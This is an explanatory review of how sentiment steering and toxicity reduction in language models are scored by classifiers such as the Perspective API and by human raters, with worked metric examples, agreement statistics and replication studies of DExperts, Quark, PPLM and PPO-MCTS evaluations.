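# Human raters and automatic reward models as judges of sentiment steering and toxicity reduction

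## The steering tasks and the scores reported on them

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the continuation. By default, continuations read much like the model's training data, which is largely web text, so they can be gloomy or abusive. Steering means changing the model's training, its decoding (the procedure that picks tokens from the probabilities) or its internal activations so that its continuations have a chosen property. Researchers have worked most on two properties, sentiment (positive or negative) and the absence of toxic language.

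Researchers evaluate a steering method by having either people or a classifier, a second model that sorts text into categories, judge its continuations. Human judging is slow and costs money. A standard toxicity test produces 250,000 continuations per method, and no research group pays people to read that many. Most published scores therefore come from classifiers, with a small human study alongside. In several of the best-known papers, the classifier that produced the scores had also supplied the training signal.

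### The two sets of prompts

In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) built the sentiment prompts that later papers reuse. They took sentences from OpenWebText, a corpus of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in half, and kept first halves of four to ten tokens. To sort 100,000 of these prompts by sentiment, they used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, to generate 25 continuations of each prompt, and a sentiment classifier to label every continuation positive or negative. The 5,000 "neutral" prompts each led to 12 or 13 positive continuations, the 2,500 "negative" prompts to none, and the 2,500 "positive" prompts to 24 or 25.

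The names therefore describe how the classifier rates the text GPT-2 tends to write after a prompt, not the wording of the prompt. "Trust in automation can only evolve from" is a neutral prompt in this sense. The sorting also determines the baseline scores. Unsteered GPT-2 scores 0.00 percent positive on the negative prompts, 50.02 percent on the neutral ones and 99.08 percent on the positive ones. The hard version of the task is to steer against the prompt, towards positive text after a negative prompt or the reverse. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) tests only this version.

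*RealToxicityPrompts* is the standard source of prompts for toxicity. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it by cutting sentences from OpenWebText in half. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal bands of toxicity score, 100,000 in all. About 22,000 of the resulting prompts are themselves toxic and about 77,000 are not.

Steering papers usually test on the non-toxic prompts. Liu, Sap and colleagues drew 10,000 of them at random because they were concerned about users unexpectedly receiving harmful text. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used the same 10,000 in *Quark*. These prompts are a real test because unsteered models can produce toxic text from them. For each of five unsteered models, including GPT-3, Gehman and colleagues found at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 44 to 60 percent of the non-toxic prompts.

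In both tasks, the model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each at most 20 tokens long, so many break off mid-sentence. It uses nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9. Because of this randomness, a single continuation would show little about what the model tends to write. Some published comparisons depart from the procedure to save time. Liu, Sap and colleagues ran PPLM, one of the older methods, on only a tenth of the prompts because it needs about 25 seconds per continuation, compared with a tenth of a second for plain GPT-2.

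### The steering methods

Some methods retrain the model. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues ordinary training on text that already has the desired property. For detoxification, Liu, Sap and colleagues used the 2 percent of OpenWebText documents with the lowest toxicity scores. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the model writes continuations, a reward function scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring continuations more probable.

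Quark uses the same kind of reward but a simpler method. It sorts the model's own continuations into five equal groups by reward, puts a special token for the group in front of each continuation, and trains the model to generate the text that follows it. At test time, the model gets the token for the highest-reward group.

Other methods leave the model as it is and interfere with its choice of tokens. GeDi uses a smaller language model that has learned to write to a label such as "positive" or "negative", and applies Bayes' rule to that model's probabilities to find the next tokens that favour the wanted label. DExperts uses two extra language models, an "expert" that has trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" that has trained on undesirable text. If $z$ stands for the base model's raw scores for all possible next tokens, and $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ for those of the expert and the anti-expert,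 DExperts samples from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\right)$$

where softmax is the function that turns raw scores into probabilities and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Liu, Sap and colleagues chose 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 in either direction for sentiment, after weighing control against fluency.

PPO-MCTS, the method of Liu, Cohen and colleagues, starts from a model already trained with PPO. This training also produces a value model, which estimates the reward an unfinished text will receive once complete. Engineers normally discard the value model, but PPO-MCTS uses it to guide a tree search. Before choosing each token, the program tries several possible next steps, scores them with the value model, and favours the tokens that the search visited most.

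A third group of methods changes the network's internal activations while it generates text. PPLM (plug-and-play language models) uses a classifier's gradients, which show how a small change in the network's hidden state would change the classifier's output, to shift the hidden state toward the desired output at each step. Activation steering takes less compute because it adds a fixed vector to the activations of one or more layers. Researchers often obtain this vector by subtracting the model's average activations on texts without the target property from its average activations on texts with it.

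### From a continuation to a sentiment score

The usual sentiment judge is a DistilBERT model, a compact version of Google's BERT, distributed by Hugging Face and trained on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences that people labeled positive or negative. Liu, Sap and colleagues say their classifier was trained on SST-5, the five-grade version of the same collection, but Lu and colleagues and Liu, Cohen and colleagues both link to the SST-2 model. All three papers probably used the same classifier, since Lu and colleagues reuse the figures from Liu, Sap and colleagues in their own tables.

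The classifier reads a text and computes two raw scores, $a^{+}$ for positive and $a^{-}$ for negative. Softmax turns them into a probability that the text is positive:

$$p = \frac{e^{a^{+}}}{e^{a^{+}} + e^{a^{-}}}$$

Each continuation gets the label of the more probable class, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. For $N$ prompts with 25 continuations each, the success rate is the number of continuations with the target label divided by $25N$.

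The judge has no neutral label, so it must label a flat statement about a bus timetable as positive or negative. A continuation with a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99. The judge was also trained to classify sentiment on film reviews, while the prompts come from web pages on any subject.

Papers also differ in which sentiment they count when reporting negative steering. Lu and colleagues give the percentage of continuations labelled positive, so lower is better, while Liu, Cohen and colleagues give the percentage with the desired sentiment, so higher is better. Quark's 27.50 percent positive on positive prompts is therefore a success rate of 72.50 percent.

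### What a Perspective score means

Nearly everyone has measured toxicity with the Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, published by Perspective API, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. A program sends the service a text and gets back a score between 0 and 1.

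According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between three and ten crowd workers rated each comment in the training data, and the comment's final label was the share of them who called it toxic. If six out of ten did, the label was 0.6. The model learns to predict that share for comments it has not seen, and that prediction is the score. Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, likewise explains that a score of 0.8 means eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic.

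Gehman and colleagues support this reading by noting that the developers had calibrated the 2020 version, rescaling its raw outputs against labelled data so that about 70 percent of comments scoring around 0.7 are toxic. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version with a different architecture, which processes raw bytes instead of words, but its main output is still a single toxicity probability.

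A Perspective score therefore measures how many readers would object to a text, not how bad the text is. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled slur that half the raters miss. Perspective has a separate attribute for severe toxicity, but the standard steering metrics use the plain toxicity score. The scale is not permanent either. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) documents that Jigsaw has retrained the model over the years, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will be switched off after 31 December 2026.

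Gehman and colleagues defined the two summary figures that almost every later paper reports. Write $s_{ij}$ for the toxicity score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, without the prompt, and $M_i$ for the highest of the 25 scores on that prompt:

$$M_i = \max(s_{i1}, s_{i2}, \ldots, s_{i25})$$

Average maximum toxicity is the mean of these maxima over all $N$ prompts:

$$\text{average maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i$$

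Toxicity probability is the share of prompts on which at least one continuation reaches 0.5:

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } M_i \geq 0.5}{N}$$

(Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that the original paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic and the original code does not. It rarely matters.)

Both figures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they can look alarming for a model whose typical output is harmless. If every prompt carried the same chance $q$ of a toxic continuation on any single draw, the toxicity probability would be $1 - (1-q)^{25}$. Liu, Sap and colleagues report 0.520 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 3 percent. Quark's 0.035 corresponds to about 0.14 percent. These are lower bounds, because prompts differ in risk, and with unequal risks the overall share of toxic continuations must be higher to give the same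 toxicity probability. A model can score as toxic on half the prompts while writing something toxic about once in 35 tries. Someone who reads one continuation of each prompt would see a much smaller gap between GPT-2 and Quark than the reported toxicity probabilities show. Pozzobon and colleagues also use a plainer metric, toxic fraction, which is the share of all continuations that score as toxic.

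### When a classifier becomes a reward model

Liu, Cohen and colleagues use "reward function" to mean a function that takes a prompt and its finished continuation and returns one number for how desirable the text is. A reward model is a model used as this function. The term often refers to a model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, as in chatbot training. In sentiment steering and detoxification, it usually refers to the same off-the-shelf classifier described above. The classifier becomes a reward model, without being changed, when an algorithm adjusts a language model to raise the classifier's score.

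Lu and colleagues use the DistilBERT model's probability as the reward for positive sentiment. For toxicity, they use the Perspective score, reversed so that 1 means non-toxic and 0 means toxic. Training uses the score rather than the label, so a continuation that scores 0.9 earns more reward than one that scores 0.6, even though the success rate counts both as successes.

If reward were the only aim, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. PPO therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. Leaving aside some details of how the algorithm spreads credit over the tokens, the quantity it tries to raise for a prompt $x$ and continuation $y$ is

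$$r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{p_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $r$ is the classifier's reward, $p_{\theta}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to each token $y_t$, and $p_0$ is the probability that the original model gave to it. The penalty grows when the model in training gives high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the original model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Quark has a similar penalty. When Lu and colleagues strengthened it, the text became more fluent but slightly more toxic, so choosing the penalty's strength means balancing reward against fluency.

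### Goal, fluency and topicality

A steered continuation can have the intended property and still be useless, so the papers evaluate three things: whether it has that property (the goal), whether it is grammatical and coherent (fluency), and whether it follows naturally and relevantly from its prompt (topicality).

In all three steering papers, human raters judge whether the text meets the goal, whether it is fluent, and whether it stays on topic. For the automatic scores, a classifier judges the goal, and perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the larger model GPT-2 XL, serves as at best a rough stand-in for fluency. The papers also measure diversity by counting distinct word sequences across the 25 continuations. None of the papers scores topicality automatically, so a method that answers every prompt with praise for a film could do well on the classifier's count, and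 only the human raters would judge whether the praise was relevant to the prompt.

### A worked example

In this example, a model steered towards positive sentiment continues the prompt "The last train was cancelled, so we" five times instead of the usual 25. The prompt and the scores are invented.

| Continuation | Probability of positive | Label | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| walked home by the river and had a lovely evening | 0.98 | positive | 0.02 |
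| a wonderful, heartfelt film with superb acting | 0.99 | positive | 0.02 |
| took a taxi, which was fine | 0.56 | positive | 0.02 |
| waited two hours in the cold for nothing | 0.01 | negative | 0.04 |
| cursed the idiots who run this miserable railway | 0.02 | negative | 0.71 |

Three of the five labels are positive, so the success rate is 60 percent. The average reward is the mean of the probabilities, 0.51. If training turned the lukewarm taxi sentence into a delighted one with a probability of 0.99, the average reward would rise to about 0.60 and the success rate would stay at 60 percent. The film sentence has the highest reward in the table, although it doesn't fit the grammar of the prompt.

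The maximum toxicity on this prompt is 0.71, which is above 0.5, so the whole prompt counts as toxic. If a second prompt's five continuations have a maximum of 0.19, average maximum toxicity over the two prompts is (0.71 + 0.19) / 2 = 0.45. Toxicity probability is 1 out of 2, or 0.5, although only one continuation in ten is toxic. If Perspective had given the railway sentence 0.48 instead of 0.71, average maximum toxicity would have been about 0.34 and toxicity probability would have been zero for the same text.

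## How people are asked to judge steered text, and how reliable they are

Many of the human studies that accompany these automatic scores copy the design that Liu, Sap and colleagues used for DExperts.

### The DExperts rating study

For toxicity, the researchers randomly chose 120 of their 10,000 non-toxic prompts. They compared DExperts with four other systems (plain GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi), sampling two continuations of every prompt from each system in each pairing, for a total of 120 × 4 × 2 = 960 comparisons. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each comparison. Each worker saw the prompt and both continuations and chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical, with the option to call them equal on any question.

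The sentiment study used 30 neutral, 30 positive and 30 negative prompts. The neutral prompts count twice because the researchers steered them in both directions, which brings the total to 120. The study also added CTRL to the four other rival methods, so it had 120 × 5 × 2 = 1,200 comparisons.

The published charts give the share of all individual answers that favoured DExperts, the other system or neither, without first taking a vote among the three workers who judged each pair. For toxicity, each share is calculated from 720 answers on 240 comparisons. A share of 50 percent could mean that the workers were unanimous on every pair and DExperts won half of them, or that they split on nearly every pair. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, note that the DExperts paper gives no agreement figure that would distinguish these cases.

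Quark's human study kept the design, with 1,200 comparisons for toxicity and 2,400 for sentiment. Liu, Cohen and colleagues borrowed Quark's questions and interface for PPO-MCTS, which they compared with plain PPO in 400 pairs for sentiment and 200 for toxicity. By then the questions had this form:

- **Sentiment:** "which has more positive/negative sentiment?"
- **Toxicity:** "which one is less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable?"
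- **Fluency:** "which one is more grammatically correct and coherent?"
- **Topicality:** which one is more "natural, relevant, follows logically from the prompt", and also keeps its tone, word choice and structure consistent.

The toxicity question repeats the adjectives in Perspective's own definition, so raters and the classifier start from the same idea of toxicity. The topicality question causes trouble when the task is to steer against the prompt, because a cheerful continuation of a gloomy sentence does what the task requires but breaks the tone. "Coherent" in the fluency question overlaps with "follows logically" in the topicality question, so raters have to guess how the two differ.

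### Comparisons, labels and scales

A pairwise comparison shows which of two systems does better, but not how well either does. Suppose raters noticed only success or failure, and systems A and B succeeded independently with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. A would win when it succeeded and B failed, and its lead over B would be

$$p_A(1-p_B) - p_B(1-p_A) = p_A - p_B$$

A lead of five points could come from success rates of 95 and 90 percent or of 15 and 10 percent.

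The same formula helps to interpret the DExperts toxicity ratings. Raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 in 21 percent of their answers and more toxic in 11 percent. If they had counted only plainly toxic text, this ten-point lead would require at least 10 percent of GPT-2's continuations to be toxic. The toxicity probability in the previous section implied a minimum of about 3 percent. Raters were probably also reacting to milder differences, which a yes/no threshold would ignore.

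Yes/no labels directly estimate the share of outputs with a trait such as toxicity, and researchers can compare that share with a classifier's success rate. In *CausalDetox* (2026), two raters marked each output as toxic or non-toxic and scored its fluency as 0, 1 or 2, without knowing which method had produced it. This blinding mattered because both raters were co-authors. Labelling a random sample is inefficient when toxic text is rare, because most of the sample will be harmless. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), DeepMind researchers therefore oversampled continuations with high Perspective scores, for a total of 300 texts per setting, and reweighted the answers to correct for the oversampling. Raters judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt, choosing "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" or "not toxic". The researchers dropped the "not sure"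 answers, counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and took the average.

Rating scales can capture degree, which matters for a property like emotional intensity. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), two annotators scored emotional intensity from 0 to 100. But people use scales differently, so one rater's 60 may be another's 80. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the rater only has to rank two texts.

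### Measuring agreement

*CausalDetox* uses the simplest measure of agreement, the percentage of cases in which raters give the same answer. This measure is misleading when one answer dominates. Two people who each labelled 5 percent of texts toxic at random would still agree 90.5 percent of the time. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* uses correlation, which does not detect a constant difference between raters. If one rater always gives 20 points less than the other, the correlation is still perfect.

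Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance. Its formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between raters of the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if the same answers had landed on items at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative when raters disagree more than chance would produce. It copes with any number of raters and with missing answers. It can also treat some disagreements as larger than others: the DeepMind researchers set "not toxic" to 0, "not sure" to 0.5 and both toxic labels to 1, and used the difference as the size of the disagreement.

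In this invented case, three raters judge four pairs of continuations:

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Disagreeing pairs of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | A | A | equal | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | B | equal | equal | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | A | B | equal | 3 of 3 |

Raters disagree in 7 of 12 cases, so the observed disagreement $D_o$ is 0.583. The table has six answers of "A", two of "B" and four of "equal". These twelve answers form 66 pairs, of which 15 + 1 + 6 = 22 match and 44 do not, so the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$, is 44/66 = 0.667. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.583/0.667 = 0.125. The raters agreed in 42 percent of cases, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

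### Agreement in practice

Published figures for rater reliability on generated or toxic text range from barely above chance to high. Two studies of steering asked for pairwise choices. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five raters made 200 comparisons each of emotional expression and fluency. In *CMD* (2023), nine annotators compared detoxified continuations for coherence and consistency, with ties allowed. They earned five cents per judgement, which took about 30 seconds. *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* (2024) covers Mechanical Turk ratings of machine-written replies to hate speech. For *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), two annotators marked the toxic words in programmers' comments on each other's code.

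| Study | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *ToxiSpanSE* | toxic words in a comment | alpha 0.81 |
| *CMD* | coherence, consistency | Fleiss' kappa 0.63 to 0.76 |
| *Psychological Steering in LLMs* | emotional expression, fluency | alpha 0.59 |
| *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* | toxicity | alpha 0.53 |
| *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* | toxicity | alpha 0.48 |
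| *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* | fluency | alpha 0.35 |
| Dinkar and colleagues | fluency of DExperts and its rivals | alpha 0.13 |

(Fleiss' kappa is another chance-corrected statistic, for answers that fall into categories.)

Fluency has the two lowest agreement values, although one might expect people to agree more about grammar than about offence. Dinkar and colleagues suggest that this is because current systems seldom make grammatical errors, so raters who are asked about grammar have little basis for telling two texts apart.

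High figures can also come from averaging. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, collected more than 7,000 ratings of emotional tone and text quality from 190 people, and report a reliability of 0.71 to 0.87. Ten people rated each set of prompts. The Spearman–Brown formula links the reliability $r$ of one rater to the reliability $R_k$ of the average of $k$ raters:

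$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If the reported range describes averages of ten raters, a single rater's reliability is only about 0.2 to 0.4. This is not a flaw in the study, which used averages, but a reliability of 0.8 for the average of ten raters reflects no more agreement than an alpha of about 0.3 for individual raters.

### Two repeats of the DExperts ratings

ReproHum is a project in which more than 20 laboratories repeat published human evaluations. In 2024, two of the laboratories repeated the DExperts toxicity study using the original 960 pairs. Both had to recruit through Prolific, another crowdsourcing site, instead of Mechanical Turk.

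González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-3*, asked 90 people all three questions. Their answers on toxicity, in percent, compare with the original ones as follows:

| DExperts against | Original: DExperts less toxic / equal / rival less toxic | Repeat: DExperts less toxic / equal / rival less toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21 / 69 / 11 | 25 / 55 / 20 |
| DAPT | 18 / 67 / 15 | 17 / 58 / 25 |
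| PPLM | 23 / 62 / 14 | 26 / 57 / 17 |
| GeDi | 20 / 64 / 16 | 20 / 60 / 20 |

Liu, Sap and colleagues concluded that raters found DExperts less toxic more often than every rival. In the repeat, DExperts again beat GPT-2 and PPLM, but it tied with GeDi and lost to DAPT. Its original leads over DAPT and GeDi were only three and four points. The standard error of such a lead would be about two points if all 720 answers per pairing were independent, and it is actually larger because each pair of texts received three answers. The original study therefore lacked firm evidence that DExperts beat those two rivals. Its ten-point lead over GPT-2 was better supported, but shrank to five points in the repeat.

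González-Corbelle and colleagues nevertheless call the evaluation reproducible, because most of the percentages changed only moderately. Dinkar and colleagues repeated only the fluency question and concluded that they could not reproduce the result. The two groups reached different conclusions partly because their raters answered differently. When comparing DExperts with DAPT, the original workers preferred DExperts for fluency in 26 percent of answers, González-Corbelle and colleagues' participants in 30 percent, and Dinkar and colleagues' participants in 42 percent.

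Dinkar and colleagues had split the pairs into 32 batches with three raters each, and alpha ranged from −0.08 to 0.35 between batches. When they raised the number of raters to 20 for the two best and two worst batches, all four alphas moved to between 0.12 and 0.23, so most of the spread had come from having so few raters. The extra raters also reversed the fluency result against DAPT. Telling raters to look for gibberish and repetition, a stricter definition of fluency, brought no consistent improvement.

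Seven of the 12 original raters of these batches accepted an invitation to repeat the task about a month later. Their new answers agreed with their own earlier ones at an alpha of only 0.46, so differences of opinion cannot explain all the disagreement between raters.

### A repeat of a sentiment-transfer evaluation

Sentiment transfer means rewriting a text to be more positive or negative, as when "It is a nice day" becomes "It is a truly magnificent day!" *ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of a 2022 evaluation of this task by Reif and colleagues. Raters scored how much of the original meaning survived when a system made a text more positive, on a scale from 0 to 100, but did not rate sentiment.

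Onderková and colleagues used the original 50 sentences and the outputs of the same five automatic methods and human writers. As before, three people rated each output. Onderková and colleagues recruited their six raters on Prolific, whereas Reif and colleagues had employed six professional annotators.

| Source of the rewritten text | Original mean | Repeat mean |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase prompt | 90.3 | 45.6 |
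| Unsupervised translation method | 86.8 | 73.4 |
| Prompt with varied examples (the proposed method) | 86.5 | 65.0 |
| Human writers | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Dual reinforcement learning | 85.3 | 68.3 |
| Prompt without examples | 69.7 | 49.7 |

The average fell from 84 to 63 in the repeat, and every original mean lies above the 95 percent confidence interval of its repeat. The order of the systems also changed, which matters more to anyone comparing them than a uniform drop would. The paraphrase prompt went from first place to last, human writers ranked first, and the rank correlation between the two studies was −0.20. Reif and colleagues had found their method comparable to human writing, but in the repeat it scored almost ten points lower than human writing. Agreement among the new raters was poor, with an alpha of 0.10, and leaving out any one of them made little difference.

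Onderková and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the Prolific raters had no calibration session, whereas Reif and colleagues' annotators began by rating ten examples and asking questions. Calibration matters here because the question is counterintuitive. A rater must decide whether "truly magnificent" preserves the meaning of "nice" when the rewrite is supposed to change the feeling. The second is that people may expect more of AI than they did in 2021, when the original ratings took place. The repeat can't separate these causes from the change of raters, but the missing session is more likely to be the main cause, since higher expectations alone would not explain why ratings for the paraphrase prompt fell so much further than the rest.

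Some repeat studies do match the original. Steen and Markert (2025), in *ReproHum #0744-02*, repeated ratings of whether paraphrased questions kept their meaning and found the original study highly reproducible, given extra material from its authors. However, judging whether a paraphrased question keeps its meaning is more clear-cut than judging whether a sentence made happier does.

### Why people disagree about toxicity

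Some disagreement comes from the text being rated. The DeepMind researchers found that 20 tokens can be too little context to judge toxicity, and that cutting the text off there can make a harmless word look like an obscene one. Human ratings and automatic scores tended to agree more on longer continuations. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of methods for software developers' communication, lists unclear guidelines as another cause. If some raters report a personal reaction and others apply stated criteria, they will disagree even if they read the text alike.

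Other disagreement comes from raters' backgrounds and attitudes, not carelessness, so asking them to concentrate harder would not resolve it. A slur that a group has reclaimed may sound friendly to its members and offensive to outsiders. Someone who doesn't speak a dialect may hear aggression in its ordinary words, and someone who thinks people take offence too easily will label less text as toxic.

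An average rating hides differences between groups of raters. The DeepMind researchers had raters judge continuations of tweets in African-American English and in a variety they call White Aligned English. For the unsteered model, the mean toxicity was 0.11 (standard error 0.04) for African-American English and 0.10 (standard error 0.02) for White Aligned English, although the classifier had found a clear gap. These means suggest that raters as a whole saw little difference, but they cannot show whether speakers of African-American English would have given the same answers as everyone else.

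A majority vote hides more of the disagreement among readers. Suppose 20 percent of readers would find a text toxic because it demeans a group they belong to, and the rest would not. A random panel of three would include no such readers 51 percent of the time and a majority of them only about 10 percent of the time, so the vote would usually clear the text. The average of the labels would converge on 0.2 over many panels, and a rule that one objection is enough would flag the text about half the time. Agreement statistics can't settle which rule is right, because that depends on whether the aim is to please most readers or to avoid hurting any group of them.

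Contested text can drop out even earlier, when training data is selected. Liu, Sap and colleagues trained the toxic anti-expert in DExperts on comments that at least half the annotators had called toxic, and the non-toxic expert on comments that none had. Comments that only a minority called toxic went into neither set, so DExperts was not directly trained on them.

### Reference or noisy instrument

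Human ratings are arguably the right standard for checking automatic scores, because sentiment and toxicity are defined by how readers interpret a text. Perspective's score is itself a prediction of how human raters would judge a text. If a large and suitable group of people finds a text harmless, a classifier can't prove them wrong.

In practice, a study puts a specifically worded question to three strangers for each pair of texts. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) examined 97 papers and found that many describe their rating procedures too loosely for others to repeat them. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), GPT models labelled toxic language more consistently than the human annotators did, but this doesn't show that the models were right, because a classifier can give the same text the same wrong score every time.

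Random error in human ratings shrinks with more data. If alpha is taken as a rough estimate of one rater's reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of a three-rater average at 0.73 for toxicity in the DeepMind study and 0.31 for fluency in the DExperts repeat. Reaching 0.75 for fluency would take 20 raters. Researchers who only want to rank systems can add more pairs instead of more raters per pair. Adding raters or pairs does not correct systematic error. If a confusing question lowered the scores in the sentiment-transfer repeat by 21 points, a thousand more raters with the same instructions would only measure the lower figure more precisely. A large, clearly worded toxicity study is therefore a good reason to overrule a classifier, but a lead of three or four points in a study the size of the DExperts one is not enough.

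## The same systems scored by people and by classifiers

In the papers on PPLM, DExperts, Quark and PPO-MCTS, published between 2019 and 2023, both people and a classifier judged whether steering had reached its goal. People and classifiers nearly always rate the same system higher, but they often differ on how much better it is. They differ most on toxicity, and much of that difference comes from how the standard toxicity score is calculated.

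### Sentiment in PPLM

In *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues tested PPLM on 15 short openings such as "The chicken" and "The lake". For each opening, they drew three samples steered towards very positive text and three towards very negative text. PPLM has an optional ranking step, which generates several texts and keeps the one that its own sentiment classifier scores highest, so they also tested plain GPT-2 with ranking and PPLM without it.

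The automatic score came from a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, separate from the steering classifier, which was trained on SST-5. The human score was the majority answer of three annotators, who compared two texts side by side and chose the one that better showed the target sentiment, or answered "both" or "neither".

| System | Accuracy, human (%) | Accuracy, classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
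| GPT-2 | 19.3 | 52.2 |
| GPT-2 with ranking | 41.5 | 62.2 |
| PPLM without ranking | 39.6 | 64.4 |
| PPLM with ranking | 73.7 | 78.8 |
| Weighted decoding | 18.9 | 52.2 |
| CTRL | 76.7 | 96.6 |
| GPT-2 tuned for positivity | 13.3 | 77.8 |

(Weighted decoding multiplies each token's probability by the sentiment classifier's probability. CTRL is a larger language model that learned to write to labels, here a review with a high or low rating. The last model is a GPT-2 that other researchers had tuned with reinforcement learning on human judgements, and it took only the positive half of the test.)

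Plain GPT-2 scores 52.2 percent with the classifier because the classifier has no neutral label. If a system ignores its target and a share $s$ of its texts come out positive, it succeeds at rate $s$ on the positive targets and $1-s$ on the negative ones, which averages to 50 percent whatever $s$ is. The annotators could answer "neither", so such a system can score well below 50 percent with them. When the target was positive, they chose plain GPT-2 in only 3.7 percent of comparisons.

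This difference in scale explains much of the mismatch between the human and classifier gains from plain GPT-2 to full PPLM. The human figure rises by 54 points and the classifier's by 27, but the classifier's could have risen by only 48. Full PPLM achieved 67 percent of the possible improvement as judged by people and 56 percent as judged by the classifier.

The scale does not explain the tuned GPT-2's results. Its classifier score is almost the same as full PPLM's, yet annotators who compared the two directly chose PPLM in 84.4 percent of cases and the tuned model in 13.3 percent. (Another table in the paper gives the tuned model 26.7 percent, which still leaves a wide gap.) CTRL also scores 20 points higher with the classifier than with people. It wrote in the style of product reviews, which are probably easy for a classifier trained on film reviews to label.

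A system's human score also varies with the system it is compared against. Full PPLM scored 61.1 percent in comparisons with weighted decoding, 70.0 percent with CTRL and 84.4 percent with the tuned GPT-2. Some of this variation is chance, since each figure comes from only 30 to 90 comparisons.

### Sentiment from DExperts to PPO-MCTS

The later papers used the pairwise comparisons described in the previous section. If raters noticed only success or failure, a system's lead would equal the difference in success rates, so the raters' leads and the classifier's results can be compared on one scale. Lu and colleagues' ratings for Quark provide twelve such cases, all with prompts that oppose the target. Figures show Quark's lead in percentage points.

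| Quark against | Positive steering: classifier difference | Positive steering: raters' lead | Negative steering: classifier difference | Negative steering: raters' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47 | 54 | 72 | 33 |
| DAPT | 32 | 36 | 60 | 39 |
| CTRL | 28 | 34 | 52 | 30 |
| GeDi | 20 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| DExperts | 10 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| PPO | 3 | 10 | 5 | 16 |

For positive steering, Quark's leads among raters follow the classifier's closely and are always four to seven points larger. For negative steering, the raters and the classifier again agree on the direction, but the raters' leads for Quark over GPT-2, DAPT and CTRL are only about half to two-thirds as large as the classifier's figures imply. This is partly because raters compare degrees of negativity. The classifier labels fewer than 1 percent of GPT-2's continuations of positive prompts as negative, yet raters found GPT-2's text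 more negative than Quark's in 14 percent of comparisons. Some of Quark's supposedly negative texts may also have seemed neutral to readers, but pairwise answers cannot show this.

Liu, Sap and colleagues found a stronger human preference in the same kind of test. Their raters judged DExperts better at negative steering than GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM in 62 to 78 percent of cases, and about level with GeDi. The classifier's success rates were 64 percent for DExperts, 60 percent for GeDi and at most 21 percent for the others, so DExperts and GeDi were nearly tied on this measure too.

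Quark has a higher classifier success rate than DExperts on this task, and raters in the Quark study preferred it to DExperts by 37 percent to 29. The same raters chose Quark over GPT-2, CTRL and DAPT in only 47 to 51 percent of comparisons, while raters in the DExperts study chose DExperts over mostly the same systems in 62 to 78 percent. The two studies used different raters and samples, so these percentages can't be compared directly, and only the head-to-head comparison shows which of the two systems readers prefer.

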